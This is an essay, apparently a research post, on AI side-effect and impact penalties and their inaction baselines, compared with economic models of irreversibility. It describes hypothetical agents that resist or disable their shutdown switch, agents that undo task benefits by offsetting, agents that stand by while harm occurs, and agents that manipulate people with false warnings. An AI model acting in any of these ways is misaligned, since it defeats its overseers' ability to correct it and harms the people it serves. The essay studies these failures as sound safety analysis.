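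The rollouts also need a good model. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents perfect knowledge of what the noop would do, which is possible in a small grid but seldom elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues object that the rollout assumes the agent will never act again. If an agent jumps, the rollout compares the jump with doing nothing as though the agent will make no attempt to land. They suggest predicting what the agent would do next, for instance by assuming it follows its current policy.

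### The open door

The same assumption causes trouble when the agent could repair the damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it.

Suppose that reaching the store is worth 50 and that the weighted penalty for a broken vase is 10. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent loses 10. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the total is 40. Closing the door does not return the 10, so the agent still ends up with 40 at best, after an extra step. If the penalty counts all changes, the agent may lose another 10 for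 saving the vase.

The stepwise penalty is a sunk cost, because the agent incurs all of it when it opens the door and cannot recover any of it by closing the door. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for as long as the world differs from the baseline, and the penalty stops when the agent removes the difference. In the door example, the vase is whole in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the same rule gave the agent in the conveyor belt example a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

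Krakovna discussed this problem in her post on baselines from the same year, which Flo summarized for the Alignment Newsletter as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. In one of her examples, a car keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so stopping would probably incur a penalty. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

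The same research group had changed its advice. In the earlier paper with the conveyor-belt vase, the group proposed a variant of Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline, partly because it prevented offsetting. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended measuring inaction from the beginning of the episode, because some offsetting is needed. The door is a worked example, and their experiments covered interference and ordinary side effects but no case where the agent had to undo something. The argument is convincing without an experiment because the missing incentive follows directly from how the penalty works.

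Designers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong and colleagues chose it in 2025 because it avoids penalizing one action several times. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines side effects in a way that leaves a similar gap. Suppose an agent opens outside access to a database for a task and then leaves it open, though it could close it in a second. Opening the access is freely reversible, and leaving it open is the null action, so neither counts as a side effect, even if a thief then copies the records.

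### Harms and benefits with the same structure

According to Krakovna and colleagues, offsetting is desirable when the effect is not part of the task's objective and undesirable when it is. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, so closing it is a desirable way to undo a harm that the agent caused. Returning the vase to the belt is undesirable because it undoes the benefit that the task was meant to produce.

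Undiscounted loss-only reachability, measured against inaction since the start, seems to distinguish these cases. It gives the agent a reason to close the door but no reason to break the rescued vase, because the benefit here is a gain in options and the harm is a loss of them. However, many useful jobs, such as deleting a computer virus or demolishing an unsafe building, also remove options.

Two hypothetical houses show that no penalty based on reachability alone can always handle offsetting correctly. In each house, the agent earns a reward for opening the front door on a freezing day, and the cold will kill something inside unless the agent closes the door within a few minutes. One owner wants the door open to let the cat out, and the cold would kill some orchids, so the agent should close the door afterwards. The other owner wants the cold to kill a wasps' nest, so the agent should leave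 the door open.

The two problems match state for state and action for action, with the same rewards. A penalty computed only from which states the agent can reach must also match, whatever the baseline and however it treats gains or discounting, so the agent has the same incentives in both houses. With loss-only reachability and the ordinary inaction baseline, it closes the door in both, and the wasps survive. If the penalty instead uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent leaves both doors open and the orchids die.

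The designer can break the tie by giving different weights to different states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. States with living orchids could then get a high weight and states with living wasps a weight of zero. The measure would then depend on what people value as well as on reachability. In a discussion below her post, Krakovna wrote that she wanted to use as little information about human values as possible, but agreed that impact penalties were unlikely to work without any.

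### Paying for the result instead of the act

Krakovna and colleagues propose putting the missing information in the task reward. They would keep the ordinary inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task is complete. On the conveyor belt, the agent would receive 1 at each step while the vase is whole, instead of 50 for removing it, so breaking the vase would stop the reward. If the deviation is about 0.05, as before, the agent keeps the vase safe as long as $\beta$ is below about 20. In the two houses, one owner would reward the agent when the cat is outdoors and the other when the wasps are dead, so the rewards would no longer match.

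Asking designers for this much is reasonable, since saying what the task should achieve is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone. But Lindner and colleagues point out several problems. States in which the task is complete can still have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those side effects. Some tasks are also never complete, so an agent that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for each ton it produces has no finished state to preserve.

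They also warn that a reward that continues after the task is complete gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that earns 1 point per step while a vase is intact, with 1,000 steps to go, would lose 1,000 points by shutting down. Under the original reward, it would already have its 50 points and nothing more to earn. This objection is serious because impact penalties are supposed to protect shutdown, among other things, and because it applies even when the designer has described the task perfectly.

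Krakovna's post suggests another solution for tasks with occasional rewards. The designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the new baseline is a world where the vase is safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In the store example, the reward comes only on arrival, so the old baseline still applies while the agent is at the door, and the agent closes the door.

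This method works only if the reward arrives after the agent has had a chance to clean up. In the house with the orchids, the agent earns its reward for opening the door, and the baseline then restarts with the door open and the cold coming in. Krakovna would add a rollout at each restart, which would penalize the agent for the dying orchids but give it no reason to save them. The method also fails if the designer gives small rewards for progress, because each one would restart the baseline.

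Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone anything caused by reaching its goal but could undo its other effects. This gives the right result in the store example, because the broken vase results from the open door and not from being at the store. It cannot distinguish between the two houses, because there the goal is the open door itself, which causes the death of the orchids just as it causes the death of the wasps. Someone still has to specify which consequence the task was meant to achieve. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to apply the idea to tasks without a distinct goal, and they consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

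### Selling equipment back

For a firm, being able to undo a decision is valuable. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, a working paper with a journal version in 1996, calculated how much the ability to resell equipment is worth. In their model, a firm buys an amount of capital $K_1$ and later learns $e$, which determines how much the capital will earn. It can then sell some of the capital at a price $b_L$, usually below what it paid. If $R_K(K_1,e)$ is what the last unit would earn, then being able to sell that unit is worth, before discounting,

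$$E\big[\max\{b_L - R_K(K_1,e),\; 0\}\big].$$

The firm sells only when the unit would earn less than its resale price. Otherwise it keeps the unit, and the option pays nothing. Being able to sell later makes the firm more willing to invest.

In an invented example, a machine costs 10 and will earn either 16 or 2, with equal chance. If the firm could never sell it, the machine would earn 9 on average and would not be worth buying. If the firm can sell it for 6 after bad news, it gets 16 or 6, an average of 11, and should buy. The option to sell is therefore worth 2. If the firm knew the machine would earn 9, the option would be worth nothing, because the firm would never benefit from selling for 6.

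Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, use this result to correct a common explanation of why firms wait. A firm has the option to wait because it can still invest later, not because the investment is irreversible. Irreversibility removes the option to sell, which would have pushed the firm towards investing now.

The recoverable share $s$ may also be lowest in the one case where it matters, when the owner wants to sell. Abel and colleagues observe that a steelmaker wants to sell a mill when the steel market is depressed, but other steelmakers don't want one then. Office furniture is easier to sell because firms in other industries can use it. A scrubber is more like the steel mill. The authority in the plant example wants to sell its control plant only after learning that the pollutant is harmless, and by then every other owner has learned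 the same thing.

By the end of training, the agent's policy is to remove the vase from the conveyor belt and then return it. The belt moves the same way in every episode, so the agent is not waiting for new information. A firm that behaved like this would buy the machine for 10 and sell it for 6 even when it was about to earn 16. No firm would do this for profit alone, but one might if the government paid a subsidy of 50 for installing the machine and charged a fee for every day it stayed in place, which is how the agent's reward and penalty work.

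A reversal can be right even when the agent has learned nothing new. The agent leaving for the store knows from the start that the wind will break the vase if the door stays open, so it should plan to open the door and then close it. The firm decides when to reverse by comparing what the machine will earn with what a buyer will pay. To make the same comparison, the agent would need a value for keeping the vase whole, which its distance from the baseline does not provide.

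## Failure to prevent harm

A low-impact agent can fail people in three ways that its penalty may not capture. It can stand by while something else does harm, as in the burst-pipe example. It can stop halfway through a job that is dangerous to leave unfinished. It can also cause damage that the baseline already includes, so the comparison shows no difference. People disagree about whether an agent should have to prevent harm it did not cause. The other two failures, stopping at a dangerous moment and causing damage without penalty, are plainly defects, and both arise when the noop is itself unsafe.

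### The car on the winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe this weakness in their stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because the spill adds nothing to the damage from the crash in the baseline. But the agent will steer around the bend, so the spill will be the only damage that actually occurs.

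A simplified version shows how badly the comparison can go wrong. Suppose that only the car and the coffee matter, and that a crash always spills the coffee. There are then three states: nothing damaged, coffee spilled, and car wrecked with coffee spilled. After a careful turn the agent can still reach all three. After a sharp turn that spills the coffee it can reach two, and after the noop only one. With undiscounted relative reachability, the penalties for one step are:

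| Baseline | Changes counted | Careful turn | Sharp turn | Noop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noop | All changes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Careful turn | Either | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the penalty counts only losses, it treats a careful turn, a spill and a crash as equally good. If it also counts gains, it ranks the crash best and the careful turn worst, because an undamaged car and a full cup are both changes from the wreck.

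The attainable utility penalty has a further problem here. Turner and colleagues divide the change in attainable utility by the amount that the noop would leave, so that the units of the other goals don't matter. The agent's reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent could collect after taking that action, $\varnothing$ is the noop and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Say the total over all the other goals is 10 after a careful turn and 1 after a crash, with every goal worse off after the crash. The careful turn then has a penalty of 9/1, or about 6 after multiplying by the default weight of 0.67. Reaching the destination earns only 1, so the agent would do better to crash. On a straight road with a harmless noop worth 10, an action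 that lowered the total to 9 would cost less than 0.07.

Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide the penalty by the penalty for a mild action. This would avoid the tiny denominator, but a careful turn would still incur a larger penalty than a crash. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still described attainable utility under the baseline action as a natural choice of scale.

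Inaction rollouts don't solve the problem, for the same reason as in the red-light example. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted crash when it drives off, however carefully it drives afterward. A baseline of inaction from the start works better, because in it the car is still parked and the cup is full, so both a spill and a crash count as losses. But if the car is already moving at speed when the agent is switched on, the crash is in that baseline too.

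The same reasoning applies to work that an agent abandons partway. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new system and deletes each old record before it writes the new one. If it stops between the two steps, it loses a record. Under the stepwise baseline, stopping is the noop, so the agent receives no penalty for stopping even then. If the designer measures inaction from the start, the old record still exists in the baseline, so the agent has a reason either to finish moving the record or to leave it alone.

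### Choosing a safer default

Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the noop with a better default, such as following the road for a car, but they note that this is hard to define without reference to the task. A surgical robot's safe default might be to close the wound, while the agent moving records should finish the current record and then stop. Even for a car, pulling over is safe on most roads but dangerous in a narrow tunnel. In each case the designer has to know which states are safe to leave alone, and the noop was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

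In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that the noop, or doing nothing, usually has a clear meaning in a toy environment but not in the real world, and that this could be an obstacle to using such penalties there. The designer must also find out what doing nothing leads to. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues let the agents learn this by trying the noop, and assumed that nothing would change in states where an agent had not yet tried it. An agent learning this way on a winding road would have to try the noop and crash, at least in simulation, before its baseline included the crash.

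In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent's actions with that, so that the agent improves on a modest but working policy. This could handle the winding road, since even a poor driver steers. But someone has to choose what the simple policy learns, and the agent can then do any damage that policy would have done, such as scraping the curb on every bend.

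If the default policy brakes for pedestrians, failing to brake counts as a loss, just as withholding a standard treatment can count as harm when that treatment is the reference. A designer can therefore add duties to prevent harm by making the default more helpful, but has to decide which harms the default should prevent.

A safer default can also bring back the agent's incentive to resist being switched off. Suppose the designer compares the agent's actions with following the road, but the off switch still cuts the steering. Switching the agent off on a bend then causes a crash, which the penalty counts as a loss of 2/3 in the example above. The agent could avoid that loss by disabling the switch. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to change the car as well as the penalty, so that pressing the switch makes the car pull over. People would want this change anyway, because they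 can't safely use a switch that causes a crash.

### The asteroid

Even when the noop is safe, an agent that takes it may fail to prevent harms it had no part in causing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. They conclude that a single low-impact AI would not aim the laser.

In their version of the penalized reward, the AI maximizes $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task, $R$ is its impact and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. Their baseline is a world without the AI. To make that world possible, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of $R$ describes the world with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and compares how likely each combination of values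 is with and without the AI.

In a simple case, a single variable records whether the asteroid hits. The asteroid certainly hits without the AI and certainly misses with its help, so $R$ takes its maximum value of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein also cap $u$ so that no task is worth an enormous impact. If that cap is 1 and $\mu$ is greater than 1, the AI lets the asteroid hit.

The designer could lower $\mu$ until the AI helps, but Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe. Nobody knows which value is right, and a small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They instead propose two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is switched off, and in those worlds she wants to output the laser's correct horizontal coordinate. Bob does the same for the vertical coordinate. Each calculates that the laser will miss without the other's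 number, so giving the right answer has little impact. But both are switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

Under this scheme, neither AI gains anything by hiding something dangerous in its coordinate. But it works only if neither can observe the other. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that two robots that could see each other would have to explain away what they saw, and their behavior would become unpredictable. People also have to know about the asteroid beforehand, decide to deflect it and divide the job in two, so Alice and Bob can help with a rescue that people have planned but would not start one themselves.

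Armstrong and Levinstein's other workaround changes the baseline. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and people announce a year later whether it made them rich. The designer can tell the AI to have a low impact given that announcement, so it compares a world where people got rich on its advice with one where they got rich by luck. The AI can then make a good outcome more likely without penalty. However, the outcome has to be reasonably likely without the AI, or the comparison world will be strange. For example, if nobody else could deflect the asteroid, any world in which it misses without the AI's help would be an unusual one.

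### Tasks that doing nothing would make impossible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. Their method therefore adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task $i$ is to reach some state, and has a probability $F(i)$. If the agent would need $N_i$ steps to reach that state, the task contributes $F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i}$ to the reward, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

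This basic version rewards an agent for preventing losses, whatever causes them. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two states. The world starts in $x_0$ and moves permanently to $x_1$ if the agent does nothing, but the agent can choose to keep it in $x_0$. It can still move to $x_1$ later, in one step. Keeping the world in $x_0$ has the higher value whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will prevent the change unless future tasks in the changed world are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the original one. People would be glad of this if $x_1$ is a house that has burned down, but not if it is a sandwich that someone has eaten.

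To stop the agent from taking the sandwich, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent that starts each future task from the state that would exist if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent receives credit only when both agents have completed the task. If the reference agent needs $N'_i$ steps, the task's contribution becomes $F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i,\,N'_i)}$.

The agent therefore gets no credit for preserving a task that inaction would have made impossible. The reference agent can never complete such a task, so $N'_i$ is infinite and the task contributes nothing, even if the real agent could complete it immediately. Krakovna and colleagues describe the agent as indifferent to these tasks.

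The agent can even have a slight overall incentive to let the harm happen. Suppose each task in the two-state example has a probability of one half. If the agent does nothing, it is already in $x_1$ and the total is 0.5. If it keeps the world in $x_0$, it earns nothing for the task it has saved and is one step away from $x_1$, so the total is 0.495. Similarly, an agent that saved the house would lose a little because it would take longer to reach the state in which the house has burned down.

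The filter works as designed. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the sushi test, taking the dish meant a longer route to the goal. The basic agent took it in every episode anyway, while the agent with the filter never did. When a small neural network estimated the future rewards, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05 per episode, respectively. They also prove that, in a world without chance, an agent with no task can never do better than follow the default policy. This holds for any default policy, including one that lets the house burn.

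Krakovna and colleagues accept this result because bad outcomes that the agent did not cause "don't count as side effects." This is a reasonable definition of a side effect, but it fits poorly with their reason for caring about side effects. Someone who wants flowers in the vase tomorrow is equally disappointed whether the agent or the wind broke it. If future tasks are what matter, the filter prevents interference by discarding part of what matters. They leave the choice of default to future work.

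### Harm when outcomes depend on chance

The proof fails when outcomes are random. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%.

Suppose the reference agent's world is drawn separately from the real one. If the real agent does nothing, the vase has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of surviving in both worlds. If the agent keeps the person out, the chance is 90%. The agent therefore earns more future-task credit by interfering, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues would instead give both worlds the same random events, so that the vase has a 90% chance of surviving in both whether or not the agent interferes. This is easy in a simulation, where a program can reuse its random numbers, but the researchers don't know how to do it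 elsewhere. Krakovna told AXRP that she found the solution unsatisfying.

The same idea gives a common definition of harm. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some default, with everything outside the agent's control held fixed. If $U(a,\varepsilon)$ is how well off they are after action $a$ in circumstances $\varepsilon$, and $d$ is the default, the expected harm is

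$$H(a) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\max\{0,\; U(d,\varepsilon) - U(a,\varepsilon)\}\big].$$

Expected benefit is the same with the two terms reversed. An agent might keep the person out of the room but clumsily break the vase itself 10% of the time, independently of what the person would have done. The vase survives 90% of the time with or without the agent, so a comparison of averages shows no effect. A case-by-case comparison shows that in 9% of cases the agent breaks a vase that would have survived, and in another 9% it saves one that would have broken.

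Benefit minus harm always equals the change in the average, so the definition changes a decision only if the designer gives harm more weight than benefit. Many people would want this, since saving one person's vase is unlikely to console the owner of another that the agent broke. But if the default is to do nothing, $H$ is zero for doing nothing, for the same reason that the impact penalty is zero. If the default is a guard who always protects the vase, doing nothing has a harm of 10%.

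The definition also has trouble with damage that would have happened anyway. Suppose the person is about to knock over the vase and the agent breaks it a second earlier. The owner is no worse off than under the default, so the harm is zero. This may be fair to the owner, but it is a risky rule for an agent, which has to predict what would have happened. If its predictions are right nine times out of ten and it breaks ten vases that it expects to be broken anyway, it will on average destroy one that would have survived.

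Philosophers have long argued about whether people are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. *Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, introduces the dispute through trolley problems, inspired by Philippa Foot's 1967 work. In one case, a trolley without brakes can go down one track, where it may kill three people who should not be there, or another, where it may kill a worker doing their job. According to the textbook, the designer of an agent has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, what it should do in such cases.

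An inaction baseline compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is not penalized for deaths it fails to prevent. If the trolley is already heading for the three people, the agent is penalized for diverting it and killing the worker, but not for letting the three die. If the trolley is heading for the worker, the agent is not penalized for letting the worker die. A penalty on losses therefore favors leaving the trolley on its current track. That may be the right answer for someone who thinks causing harm is much worse than allowing it, but a designer who chooses this baseline adopts that view implicitly.

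### The case for privileging inaction

The strongest reason for exempting inaction from the penalty is that the designers may have given the agent the wrong goals. Turner and colleagues assume this will happen. They describe training as a series of rounds in which designers write a reward, see what the agent does and correct the reward. They interpret the penalty weight as roughly how wrong the designers think the reward might be. The penalty therefore matters most when nobody can trust the agent's view of what is good.

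An agent with mistaken goals and a general duty to prevent harm would prevent the wrong things. Suppose it is 95% sure that some activity is harmful. Stopping the activity would gain 10 if the agent is right and lose 100 if it is wrong. It calculates the expected value of stopping as 9.5 − 5, or 4.5, so it stops the activity. But if such judgments are correct only 60% of the time, the expected value is actually 6 − 40, or −34. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't help, because it uses the same faulty judgment to decide whether it is being careful.

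A general duty to prevent harm also has no natural limit, because there is always another harm to prevent. An agent can prevent more harm if it has more money, information and control, and it can prevent none if it is switched off. Turner commented on Vika's post that impact penalties have at least two purposes: stopping highly capable AI systems from seeking power catastrophically, and avoiding ordinary side effects. He thought the second was hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. From this point of view, a few burst pipes may be acceptable if the agent does not try to take control.

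Doing nothing also limits what can go wrong. If an agent's inaction really leaves the world as it would have been without the agent, people are no worse off for having built it. They still face the burst pipe, but they can deal with it as they did before they had the agent. Krakovna made a similar argument to a reader of her post who felt that killing someone by not acting was different from not killing them. She suggested that part of the intuition came from the word "killing," and asked whether it would remain if he described someone dying while the agent did nothing.

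### The case against it

Describing a death as a failure to prevent harm makes the agent sound less guilty, but the person still dies. A designer choosing how an agent should behave has to consider what will happen to people under each rule, as well as whom to blame. A rule that doesn't penalize inaction lets the asteroid hit, and that is irreversible.

Turner and colleagues' reasoning supports this objection. They want the agent to avoid irreversible changes because the designers may discover the right goal later, and correcting the agent is useless if it can no longer achieve that goal. But if the right goal turns out to be preserving the records, a correction after the pipe has burst is just as useless. Their argument is about keeping options open for the designers, and it gives no reason to care whether the agent or something else closed them. Their reason for treating inaction differently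 must be the danger of interference and resistance to shutdown.

The claim that inaction leaves people no worse off also depends on what they would have done without the agent. If a swimming pool replaces its lifeguard with a robot, and the robot watches a swimmer drown, its impact is zero compared with the noop. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare with a world in which the AI was never switched on. In that world the human lifeguard would still be at work and the swimmer would survive, so their baseline would count the drowning as an impact, provided that it allows for what people do when the robot fails to start. They note that people would probably try to switch the AI on again, and they suggest ways to make the AI ignore this. But if a designer makes it ignore too much of the human response, the baseline will also leave out the lifeguard, and the drowning will no longer count as an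 impact.

People who hand a job to an agent stop doing it themselves. In the winding road example, the agent is steering, so the passengers aren't holding the wheel. The more jobs people hand over, the less the noop resembles a world without agents. This is the strongest argument against free inaction, because it applies even if agents have no general duty to rescue anyone.

Mistaken goals can make inaction dangerous too. An agent that earns its reward by selling repairs has a reason to let a small leak become a large one, and an inaction baseline does not penalize it for waiting. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* may make this worse. It keeps adjusting the penalty weight to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but if those outcomes come from the agent's failure to act, raising the weight will make it even less likely to act.

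The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case against penalizing inaction is convincing when the duty to prevent harm is open-ended and the agent decides for itself what counts as harm and how far to go to prevent it. The case is much weaker when people have defined a specific duty, such as keeping the car on the road or pulling swimmers out of the water. An agent with a specific duty can still make mistakes, since a robot lifeguard might drag out someone who was only diving, but the duty doesn't give it a reason to seek control over everything else.

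Defining such duties requires some knowledge of what people value, just as handling offsetting correctly did in the two houses. Krakovna told AXRP that a separate impact penalty might be worthwhile even if it has to include this knowledge, because people could more easily see what it required of the agent.

An agent could warn people about harms that nobody has listed and let them decide what to do. An ordinary impact penalty may discourage such warnings. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a message from an AI could have large effects just because people report and discuss it. They also describe how to exempt one output channel from the penalty, by comparing a world with the AI to a world without it when the same message is sent in both. The agent in the archive could then report the leaking pipe without penalty, and someone else could decide whether to drill. The designer would still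 have to reward the agent for reporting, and someone would have to read the message before the pipe burst. The exemption also doesn't make the message itself safe, so an agent with the wrong goals could use a false warning to get people to act for it.

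## Which economic solutions carry over to agents

Economists have several methods for making decisions when both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. No published work seems to apply these methods to impact penalties, so the comparisons and invented examples below are original, and nobody has tested them in training. A few recent papers apply some of the economics to AI agents, mostly the value of waiting.

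### Putting both losses in one value function

In Kolstad's and Pindyck's models, the authority chooses whatever minimizes the expected total of money and damage. An agent can do the same if its reward covers both. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, with problems in which an agent learns more over time while some of its possible actions expire.

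The test for an action that will still be possible later compares two quantities. The information gain is how much better the agent does on average by choosing after the next piece of news rather than before it. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the agent loses by taking the same action later. If the information gain is at least as large as the delay cost, the agent can postpone the action. In the plant example, the information gain is $2(1-s)$, because an authority that commits to building before it hears good news wastes $4(1-s)$ half the time. The delay cost is $3m$, the average permanent damage from the first unit of pollution. The authority can therefore wait if $2(1-s) \ge 3m$, which is the same rule as before.

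In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent orders stock from two suppliers. The cheap one closes before the demand forecast improves, and the more expensive one stays open. An agent that saved its expensive orders for later earned 132.5 more on average than one that could place them at any time (95% confidence interval 57 to 213). Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge on late orders. Above about 0.54 per unit, an agent sometimes had to order early from the expensive supplier to get the best result. At a surcharge of 1, always waiting would have reduced an optimal agent's earnings by 2.6 on average, yet the trained agent that always waited still earned about 210 more than the unrestricted one. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the learning program fewer choices, not from option value.

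These agents know their reward, which includes the cost of delay. An inaction baseline sets that cost to zero. In the plant example, this means setting $m = 0$, as if all the pollution from the first period cleared harmlessly. The condition for building now, $3m + 2s > 2$, then becomes $s > 1$, which is impossible. If the plant is fully recoverable ($s = 1$), the two choices tie. Otherwise the agent waits, even if it is 99% sure that the pollutant is dangerous.

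Setting $m = 0$ makes the agent look better than it is. An authority with $m = 0$ would still build after bad news, to stop the second unit. The agent has no reason to build even then, because the second unit's damage is also in the baseline.

A task reward equal to the damage prevented would restore the authority's rule, but to write it the designer has to estimate the damage, express it in the same unit as the cost of the plant, and decide that preventing it is good. A single value function has to count doing better than inaction in the agent's favor, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* does.

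### Counting only losses that could bind

In the economic models, irreversibility generally affects today's decision only if the decision maker might later want to undo it. Under relative reachability, every lost state counts for $1/n$, whether or not anyone might want it.

In the burst-pipe example, drilling loses only one state that inaction keeps, the one with an intact wall and two soaked records. People would regret losing that state only if the records turned out to be worthless, because they would then rather have kept the wall, and they would regret the losses from doing nothing only if the records turned out to be valuable. A designer who knew how likely each outcome was could weight the states accordingly, similar to how the future-task method gives each task a probability.

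*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), citing Arrow and Fisher, works out this kind of weighting for a different problem. An agent built on a language model keeps notes in its memory and can also keep a route back to the original source. According to the paper, the route is worth keeping if its expected value in use, minus the cost of each lookup, is greater than the cost of keeping it. Cases in which the agent would not look anything up add nothing to that value. In the paper's example, using the route in one of two cases reduces the expected total of losses and costs from 1/4 to 7/32.

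Pindyck mentions an exception to the economists' condition. If the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the size of the cut, a government might make a moderate cut today to avoid one twice as large later, even if it would never want negative emissions. An undiscounted reachability measure misses this because it counts a state as fully reachable however hard it is to reach. Krakovna and colleagues note that even their discounted measure counts only the time needed to reach a state, not any reward lost on the way, and they suggest adding a term for the lost reward.

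### Comparing how quickly each side recovers

Kolstad's result depends on how fast the pollutant decays and the equipment wears out compared with how fast the authority learns. Discounted reachability already measures speed of recovery. With a discount factor of 0.99, a wall that takes 10 steps to repair counts as a loss of about 0.10, and a lake that takes 100 steps to clear by itself counts as a loss of about 0.63. The measure includes natural recovery because waiting may be the agent's best way to reach the clean lake.

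The missing part is how quickly new information arrives. For an agent, the most important information is often a correction from people. If they check its work every Friday, a change that will have faded by Friday, or that they can easily reverse at the check, doesn't limit their choices. A designer could measure which outcomes will still be reachable at the next check, instead of discounting every step at the same rate. This works only if people notice the problem when they check and the baseline includes losses from waiting.

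### Raising the threshold for action

Li's (2026) argument about AI in *Metis AI* resembles Pindyck's case for a higher threshold. Li considers tasks that people do entirely on computers but whose consequences nobody can undo, such as publishing a court sentence or committing a patient to chemotherapy. Citing Dixit and Pindyck, Li argues that these decisions need a much higher threshold for action, and that systems designed to maximize expected utility will commit too early.

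The second claim is too strong. Arrow and Fisher's landowner also maximizes expected value, but takes into account the choices that will be open later. Reinforcement learning agents value a state by the rewards they can collect from it, so an agent trained where waiting brings useful news can learn to wait. In the chemotherapy example, acting and waiting are also both irreversible, since a tumor may spread while the doctor decides.

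A higher threshold is useful only if the agent counts the benefit of acting, and an inaction baseline leaves that benefit out. The penalty weight $\beta$ is also a poor substitute for Pindyck's multiplier, because the multiplier depends on how uncertain the future harm is, while $\beta$ is fixed even when there is nothing left to learn.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured a drawback of raising the threshold for acting. It studied agents built on language models that did each other favors, some of which could harm a team that was not present. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among the favors designed as traps. But the agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same amount. The paper also tested automatic feedback on errors that the agents' edits had caused downstream, and the results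 suggest that this can help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do so. Economists value waiting because it brings information, and here the agents could get information from the feedback without giving up on the task.

### One costly intervention against many small delays

Pindyck argued for waiting mainly because a policy is a large commitment and another month of pollution is a small one. An agent faces the same contrast when it compares one intervention that loses a lot with a noop that loses very little. But it can choose the noop again at the next step, and the losses add up.

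Suppose a slow leak ruins one record an hour in an archive of 1,000 records. An agent can stop the leak by drilling through a wall, which does as much harm as losing 20 records. If the agent compares only the next hour's losses, it sees a loss of 1 from waiting and 20 from drilling, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every hour until all the records are gone.

Pindyck's authority avoids this mistake because its value function includes all future harm. It waits only because the policy may become unnecessary. Say there is a chance $q$ each hour that someone else fixes the leak. Drilling now costs 20, while waiting an hour and then drilling if necessary costs $1 + 20(1-q)$. Waiting is better only if $q$ is above 5%. With $q$ at 10%, the agent can expect to lose about 10 records by waiting for someone else to fix the leak, so it should leave the wall alone. With $q$ at 2%, it can expect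 to lose about 50 by waiting, so it should drill at once. Under an inaction baseline, it would wait even if $q$ were zero.

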